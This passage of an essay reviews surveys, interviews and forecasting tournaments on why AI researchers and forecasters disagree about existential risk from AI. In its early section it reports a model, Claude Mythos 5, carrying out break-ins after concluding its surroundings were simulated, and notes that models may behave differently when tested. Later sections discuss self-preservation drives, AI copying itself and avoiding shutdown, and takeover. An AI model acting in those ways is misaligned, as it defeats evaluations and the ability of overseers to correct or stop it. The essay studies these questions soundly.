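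Their views on timing are the most dated. Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that AI able to do all human jobs would arrive eventually, but only 32% of those 73 expected it within 50 years. Thirty said at some point that it would never arrive, usually because they couldn't see how current progress would lead there. Nine of those 30 also gave a date for it in the same conversation. The objections about fixing and testing AI don't depend on when such AI arrives, so they are still worth answering.

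### Will ordinary engineering solve the problem?

The case for trusting normal development is fairly strong. Customers don't want a product that ignores instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fix one that does. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes and fixing what had gone wrong, without first developing a general theory of air disasters.

That method works only if people notice the failures and survive them. If a far more capable AI hid its goals until nobody could stop it, engineers wouldn't get a second attempt. So the disagreement is mostly about whether weaker systems will show the same problems first, clearly enough for developers to correct them. Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but Anthropic took months to discover one of its models' break-ins.

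Tests can also mislead because a system may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The worst of the 2026 break-ins came after Claude Mythos 5 had persuaded itself that its surroundings were simulated. A model that behaves worse when it believes it is in a simulation might be safer in the real world than its tests suggest, but another model could behave better under that belief, and its tests would then understate the danger.

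The comparison with misaligned humans works as long as AI has roughly human power. A dishonest executive can do only so much damage because other people can resist and the executive needs their cooperation. Someone who thinks this limit will also apply to AI is disputing claim 1 of the AI risk argument, that AI will become far more capable than people, or claim 4, that it could gain enough power to prevail. Software can also be copied easily, unlike a person, so one flaw could appear in millions of places at once.

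Many researchers may not hold any of these objections very firmly. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that the field's inaction comes less from confident beliefs than from an unstated assumption that things go well by default, and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. Gates's interviews partly fit this, since many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society would deal with the problem. Assuming that things will go well is reasonable for most technologies, because many predicted disasters never happened. But it would make individual rebuttals less effective, since a researcher who loses an argument about testing can still assume that things will go well.

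### Did the interviews change minds?

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to do something new in their work.

They weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, so the 51% doesn't mean that half of them became more concerned. Of the people who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the unconvinced may have become more worried, but others may have understood better why they disagreed, or found the discussion interesting.

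Gates asked 58 people during the interviews whether they had changed their minds, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is probably too high, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Some people may also have said yes out of politeness, and there was no control group. People who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), so their answers probably reflected more than a passing mood.

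One person did most of the coding for the counts of objections, the coding was not blind, and nobody checked all of it. This could affect how many people Gates recorded as calling an argument valid, but not the follow-up results, because the AI researchers answered those questions themselves with a yes or no.

Stated interest was a poor predictor of action. Thirteen people said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a specific problem that suited their skills. None of them were among the 12 people who later did something new. If they had acted at the same rate as people who said they weren't interested, about three of them would have. The numbers are small enough that this could be chance, but it is a reason not to count expressions of interest as a success.

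### Which texts do researchers like?

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* reports a pilot study that Gates ran with Collin Burns. They asked 28 machine learning researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

Researchers ranked a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest, followed by Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, and they ranked a talk by Carlsmith on his power-seeking argument last. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical material. In comments, participants complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear,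 and asked for empirical evidence.

Readers of the study pointed out that the winning posts may have done well because they said little that was controversial. One wrote that Steinhardt "barely mentions alignment" and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. A researcher could rate such a text highly without changing their mind. On this view, the researchers objected to the conclusion, and better writing wouldn't have helped Carlsmith much. Gates and Burns didn't ask how much each text had changed the researchers' minds, which would have helped to settle this.

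The authors' reputations could also explain the ranking. A reader may find an idea speculative when a stranger proposes it, even if they would have found it deep coming from a respected colleague. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped.

Gates's talk doesn't fit either explanation well. It was about alignment and existential risk throughout, and Gates was not an AI researcher, yet it shared second place. It may have done well because it dealt with objections that the audience's own colleagues had raised. Participants may also have favored it because they probably knew that Gates was running the study, and Gates had not yet paid them, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticize the talk.

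Another commenter defended the uncontroversial texts as a first step, arguing that someone who starts thinking about how larger models gain unexpected abilities might be more receptive to the full argument a few months later, or even arrive at it alone. This is plausible, but testing it would require following readers over time. The approach alarmed one commenter, who thought people should choose arguments for being true rather than convincing. Someone replied that a skeptic could fairly do the same by starting with the points on which both sides agree.

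### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent?

Severin Field turned the objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts into a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a major machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

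| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
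| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with the statements in both the first and third rows, because the percentages add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, since a researcher might think that newspapers and activists exaggerate the danger but that people who build AI should still pay attention to it. The statement about concern is easy to accept, because agreeing with it doesn't require a view on how likely a catastrophe is or how much anyone should do about it. The 77% agreement therefore doesn't show that most of these experts accept the AI risk argument.

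Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals, people could turn it off, and the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive for self-preservation and gave safety research higher priority.

The survey shows that these beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts form two separate camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks, with many in the middle. Field's diagram of the clusters also linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

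Safety researchers and academics differed by only 0.36 points on whether advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, but by 1.64 on whether people could always turn it off. If this pattern holds generally, academic skeptics may already partly accept that AI could have dangerous goals but still need convincing that people couldn't stop it. The safety researchers' figures are very uncertain, though. They are all whole multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

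### Did reading an argument help?

Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four readings, with the *WIRED* article as the baseline. Russell's short piece on alignment was the best received. The other two were Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid story set in the near future, and an older essay by Bill Joy, which was mainly about other technologies. Participants' answers moved slightly toward concern after the reading, but no reading had a clear effect.

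The small sample could explain why Field's survey found no effect from the texts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of participants. Field suggests another explanation, that people have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the result doesn't require it. The survey is better evidence that a short text doesn't convert experts than that it has no effect on them.

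One expert complained in a comment, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others objected to extrapolating from trends. One of them pointed out that if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the smallest physically meaningful length.

That is a sound objection to anyone who treats a trend as a law of nature. But for the AI risk argument to hold, the trend only has to continue until AI is much more capable than people. To answer the argument, a skeptic needs a reason to expect progress to stop before then. The time horizons in METR's tests have kept growing since the survey. This doesn't prove that the growth will continue, but it makes an early stop less likely than it looked.

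### Are skeptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If Field is right, better teaching should reduce skepticism, much as Yampolskiy expects.

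The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The 15% among those familiar with scalable oversight is probably only three or four people.

Safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They know the terms because of their job, and they presumably chose the job because they were concerned. When one small group differs from everyone else on two measures, it produces a correlation between them even if there is none within either group:

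r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy ÷ (s_x × s_y)

Here *p* is the small group's share of the sample, Δx and Δy are the differences between the two groups' averages, and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations in the whole sample. Seven safety researchers out of 87 make *p* about 0.08. They scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, where the standard deviation was 1.19. Suppose they scored 2.3 points higher on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Those last two figures are guesses, but they give:

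r = 0.08 × 0.92 × 2.3 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.4 × 1.19) ≈ −0.17

Seven people could thus produce about three-quarters of the correlation. Repeating the calculation without safety researchers would show how much of it was left.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about the arguments makes people concerned. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who think the subject is silly will probably stop after an article or two. Random assignment can avoid this problem, and when Field used it, the readings made no clear difference. At the Harvard event, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

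Gates's interviews also suggest that familiarity with AI alignment doesn't matter much. A little over 60% of the researchers who had already heard of it called the first argument valid at some point, compared with a little over half of those who hadn't. One group had about 40 people and the other had 56, so the gap could easily be chance.

Field's abstract makes experts look less informed than they were. It says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Since 63% of the experts were unfamiliar with the term and 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, at least 14% must have been in both groups.

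### Skeptics inside effective altruism

Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, consider AI risk a top priority. Members who doubt the risk have therefore usually heard the argument for it, although not all of them have studied it closely. One member interviewed 22 others who thought the risk was small or that the movement gave it too much attention. The interviewer recruited them by asking for skeptics and didn't count how often each objection came up, so the interviews show what objections these skeptics have but not how common each one is.

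Some interviewees thought that AI lacked something essential to general intelligence. One argued that better statistical learning isn't evidence of progress toward whatever else evolution gave humans, and compared worrying about current AI to worrying after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The logic is sound, since improving one part of a machine doesn't supply a missing part. But the objection is hard to test unless the skeptic says what a machine without that part won't be able to do. One interviewee did predict that a computer would never give its own reasoned answer to a complex question, such as when AGI will arrive. Current models can do that, though their forecasts may be wrong.

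Others thought that intelligence gives less power than people assume, because the world is too chaotic to predict. Weather models fail after a week or two despite enormous computing power, and human societies are harder to forecast because they react to the forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI works out a perfect plan in advance, but it is less reassuring about an AI that adjusts its plan as it goes. For example, better information and faster decisions help generals win battles they can't predict in detail.

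A few interviewees accepted that the danger was real but thought that talented people were already working on it and that the movement's next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Information about how many people work on safety compared with AI development might address this objection, but arguments about machine goals don't.

Several researchers wanted evidence from real systems. One had heard plenty of big arguments but wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong, and how. Another said a peer-reviewed paper describing a preliminary version of AGI would make them more worried, whereas they could already see people starving.

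The interviewer found that some skeptics relied on arguments that others had already answered. These skeptics had never seen the replies and had stopped thinking about the subject, which supports Field's explanation in their case. But a commenter who used to be a skeptic had accepted the argument for instrumental convergence and still doubted that it mattered, because that seemed to depend on how machine learning works. The people the commenter knew who understood machine learning weren't worried, so the commenter concluded that it probably wasn't a big problem. A worried machine learning researcher might have persuaded someone in that position, but another explanation of instrumental convergence would not have helped.

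### What worries researchers most?

Researchers can take existential risk from AI seriously without it being their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted from June 20 to July 22, 2024, which asked which one thing about AI worried them most. Of the 3,718 who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% other misuse, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs and 3.4% existential risk.

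That figure depends on how narrowly one defines the category. It leaves out two other parts of the AI risk argument: alignment and control, which 4.0% named, and disempowerment, which 1.0% named. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4%, since one answer could count toward several. Even 8.4% is a small minority, but it is more than double the headline figure.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that its survey "suggests not". The survey question can't support that answer, because it let respondents name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability and is certain that AI is already spreading misinformation might well name misinformation. The median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the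 mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as forecasters and left little room for uncertainty or for other kinds of concern. That is a fair reason not to read much into the 5%. But asking for a single top worry is also limited, because it doesn't show how seriously people take their other worries. The two surveys are compatible if most researchers see a small chance of catastrophe and are more concerned about other things.

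Researchers were much more optimistic than the British public, whose answers come from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI will not have a positive impact | Under 1% | 36% |

The two groups' views on particular harms were closer, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between those in Britain and the rest.

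About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more worried about hype (10% against 2%). People in Gates's interviews who thought such AI would never arrive were also less likely to accept the arguments about its dangers. A researcher who rejects claim 1 has little reason to think about the other four. However, most researchers who thought AGI was inevitable had some other main worry, so convincing someone of claim 1 may do little to make them worry about existential risk.

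### What evidence would change their minds?

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and improve itself with little human help (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

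These 25 people were not typical of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, looking for people who had published on the subject or thought deeply about it. Ten participants came through professional contacts, including those from an AI safety training program, or through recommendations from other participants. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding the participants' reasons than for generalizing from the figure of 20 out of 25.

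Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One professor described skepticism as "like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticize seem uninformed. A PhD student said raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get someone treated as a crackpot. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions about the limits of AI fail year after year. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

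The divide seems to be between a few leading laboratories and everyone else, not between industry and universities. In Field's earlier survey, industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, industry researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much. Gates found little difference between the two groups in 2022.

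Field and colleagues often asked participants what would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 discussed evidence or milestones. Eight mentioned coding ability, such as writing 10,000 lines of correct code or working alone on a 40-hour project. Five mentioned demonstrations of independent research, such as discovering a new algorithm, even if the system couldn't do it reliably. Others would look at whether AI made researchers ten times more productive or companies stopped needing them. Skeptical forecasters have also asked for demonstrations.

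AI has since approached some of these milestones and passed others. Its time horizon is 27 hours, not far short of 40, and it has solved famous open problems in mathematics. A skeptic could reasonably answer that mathematics is a special case. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and most of them expected the ideas to be harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but most AI research has no test that is as easy to run.

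Some of the best evidence may never reach university researchers. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release it. If companies do keep it, university researchers would have to rely on the companies' descriptions of what it could do, and many already suspect the companies of exaggerating. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether they changed their minds when AI reached the milestones they had named, or named harder ones instead.

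## Why did weeks of debate fail to bring forecasters together?

A short essay or an hour's talk may be too little to change a considered opinion, but even when the Forecasting Research Institute gave people weeks or months to argue about AI risk in 2022 and 2023, few of them changed their views much. The most likely explanation is that the two sides began with different assumptions about how the world changes and what counts as evidence, and argument alone gave neither side much reason to drop them.

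### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other dangers to humanity. The others were superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting world events, usually no more than two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for written reasons that improved others' forecasts.

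The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as high. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear war and disease, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

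The debate's format may explain the failure. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained that the debate took place in written threads among mostly anonymous users. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions.

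### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

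The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarized that person's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

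The forecasters were estimating the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people lived on but AI made all the decisions would not count, although Carlsmith and many others would call it a catastrophe.

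| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5 (and 1 who corrected a typing error) | 0 |
| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% probably overstates the effect of the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Another had come to think it more likely that people would survive an AI takeover, so that person's lower figure partly reflected the definition of the outcome being forecast. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't separate these influences.

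### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably solve the control problem in time. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the skeptics' position. The skeptics described the case for concern equally well, including instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

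Someone can summarize an argument without grasping why it is convincing. Some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Still, the result counts against Yampolskiy's view that education is the remedy for doubt, because these skeptics had studied the case for concern, questioned specialists about it and could explain it to others.

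This kind of stubbornness also appears in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponent's, about 34% described a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could often argue about the results of a joint study, whereas the forecasters mostly had only each other's reasoning because they disagreed about future events.

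### How to score a crux

The two sides might have disagreed because they expected different things of AI in the next few years. In that case, events would soon change one side's mind. To test this, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. They did this for 33 cruxes in about ten minutes each and for four in about an hour.

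Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which they define as how much, on average, the answer would change a person's belief. A question about a shocking event can score low if the person is almost sure the event won't happen.

Suppose an invented skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. This person sees a 5% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030, which would raise the estimate to 1%. If evaluators don't find it, the estimate should fall, because the possibility that they would was part of the reason for the original 0.1%. The two results must average out to the present estimate:

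(0.05 × 1%) + (0.95 × *x*) = 0.1%, so *x* ≈ 0.053%

The study measures the distance between a new estimate and the old one on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Value of information = 0.05 × D(1%, 0.1%) + 0.95 × D(0.053%, 0.1%) ≈ 0.00036

These are base-10 logarithms. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the highest possible score is about 0.0034, which is the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. The invented question is therefore worth about a tenth as much as the oracle's answer. If the skeptic gave the event a 1% chance instead of 5%, that share would fall to about 2%. In the study, the median skeptic's best question was worth 9.5% as much as an oracle's answer, and the median concerned participant's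 was worth 5.3% as much.

The same averaging rule limits how far consistent skeptics can expect their estimates to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of ever raising it to 20%. So skeptics who say that only unlikely events would change their minds aren't necessarily being evasive.

One participant noticed that their own forecast conflicted with this rule. They had estimated 0.000001%, but on a call they guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upward. They then concluded that the estimate must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

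### What could bring them closer by 2030?

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI outside a controlled environment could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being turned off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
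|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer if evaluators found nothing, which both thought more likely. On average, learning the answer would close about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point. Most of this convergence would come from concerned people becoming less worried when a danger did not appear. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find the abilities.

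The two sides might not agree in 2030 about whether an AI had avoided deactivation. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study asked what that phrase meant. It could describe a program that restarts from a spare copy, or one that breaks into secure computing clusters and runs there, which would be far harder.

Several popular topics of debate had little bearing on forecasters' risk estimates. Faster American economic growth or a law requiring tests of AI systems would not have changed the median estimate on either side. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance to AI reliably writing 10,000 lines of correct code by 2030 and a 20% chance to its solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. Neither would have raised the median skeptic's risk estimate above 0.12%. The mathematical results of 2026 were therefore unlikely to alarm such skeptics,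 who already expected AI to become very capable but doubted that it would kill everyone.

The 2030 questions the researchers tested explain little of the disagreement about 2100, though they may have missed the best questions. They also never asked how people would react if several of the events happened together. Three surprises in a row might change a skeptic's mind more than the separate answers suggest.

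### Near agreement over a thousand years

Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of the economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they differed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said this would never happen.

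Skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as driving has. They expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones, and thought people might not use powerful AI widely, either by choice or because it was too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not widely deploy it by 2100, compared with 4% among the concerned.

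A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and typical well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether AI caused them by itself or people used AI to cause them.

| When one of these happens | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
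| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole, so the skeptics' first three figures come to more than 30%.)

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which does show that many skeptics aren't complacent. But part of the agreement comes from changing the question. The final estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Counting the wider set of outcomes reduces that factor to less than five, even without looking beyond 2100. A skeptic's 30% might be mostly oppressive surveillance or widespread misery, which are terrible but aren't extinction.

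The two sides also disagreed about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%.

People who agree about the risk over the next thousand years can still disagree about how much to spend on it now, because they differ on timing. If the danger is centuries away, future generations can deal with it using better knowledge, and money spent today may do little good. It's odd for skeptics who distrust long-range forecasts to rely on one that runs to 3023, and many participants on both sides said they had little confidence in their figures.

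### The distrust of long arguments

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other side was about the number of steps in the argument. Their view partly matched Shermer's objection that any one failed step would prevent the disaster. A concerned participant called this reasoning "default-success". Concerned people tended to start from what must go right for humanity to survive, as Soares did in his reply to Carlsmith.

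Skeptics also doubted that long theoretical arguments are a reliable way to learn about the future. One compared the scenarios to Y2K, the widely feared failure of computers at the start of 2000 (though programmers had spent years fixing software beforehand). As a concerned participant summarized the objection, arguments with many steps, vague concepts such as "intelligence" and no direct evidence have often been wrong, so people should expect this one to be wrong too, even if they can't find the mistake.

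That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it has limits. Someone who doubts an argument should average over the possibility that it is sound:

risk estimate = *s* × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − *s*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a skeptic would put the risk at 20% if the argument were sound, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is. Their estimate should then be at least 2%. An estimate of 0.12% would require giving the argument at most a 0.6% chance of being sound. A general distrust of long arguments hardly justifies that much confidence that this one is unsound.

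A skeptic can answer that even if the reasoning were basically right, the risk by 2100 would be far below 20%, because AI will take longer to develop and killing everyone is difficult. These may be good objections, but they concern particular claims and no longer depend on how many steps the argument has. People can test them against evidence about robots or pathogens.

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and adjust from there. This method has earned some trust by working well over a year or two, but nobody knows whether it works over 77 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to identify. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the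 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Slow change and different comparisons

The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They expected new technology to take years to spread, old technology to survive longer than predicted, and people to react when something starts to hurt them. The concerned participants instead compared AI to humans reaching new continents, where many of the large mammals then died out. They inferred that the arrival of a more intelligent species is bad for other species. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that the evidence about early humans and their closest relatives was less bleak than they had thought. This was one of the few changes in the study that clearly resulted from learning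 a fact about the world.

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill off humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned forecasters thought it was the claim that humans will go on as before alongside something smarter.

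Skeptics also wanted to see dangerous behavior, not just reasons to expect it. They accepted that instrumental convergence was possible but said theory couldn't show that it was likely in real systems. If an AI system were found to have swung a democratic election on its own initiative, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to about 1%. Concerned people worried that the clearest demonstration might come too late to be useful. Several years without any sign of dangerous abilities would have reassured concerned people somewhat.

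### Whose change of mind would count?

For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%.

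Both groups gave less weight to the other side's authorities than to their own. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result wouldn't affect their estimate at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned participants would give some weight to superforecasters, but much less than to their own experts.

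Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly treating a peer's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than acting out of tribal loyalty. If a careful forecaster who shares a person's standards becomes alarmed, something has probably happened that would alarm that person too. But if every skeptic waits for other skeptics to change their minds, the group can't move until someone responds to the evidence first.

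### Should reasonable people have agreed?

The forecasters could see one another's estimates and still differed by a factor of more than 100. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes this look suspicious. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality.

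But the theorem requires them to start from the same probabilities, and they didn't. Suppose both sides accept a new piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and someone at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them triples, from 25 points to 76, even though both have responded correctly to the same evidence. Moving the skeptic from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence about 333 times more likely if the catastrophe were coming than if it weren't, and conversation seldom provides evidence that strong.

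Karger and colleagues also suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only once it is very powerful would make the same forecasts. The most worried participants' misjudgments of other people are stronger evidence, since they suggest that these participants had spent much of their time with people who agreed with them. But a skeptic who says 0.1% risks no more embarrassment before 2100 than someone who says 25%, so the explanation could apply to both sides.

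### How much can 22 people show?

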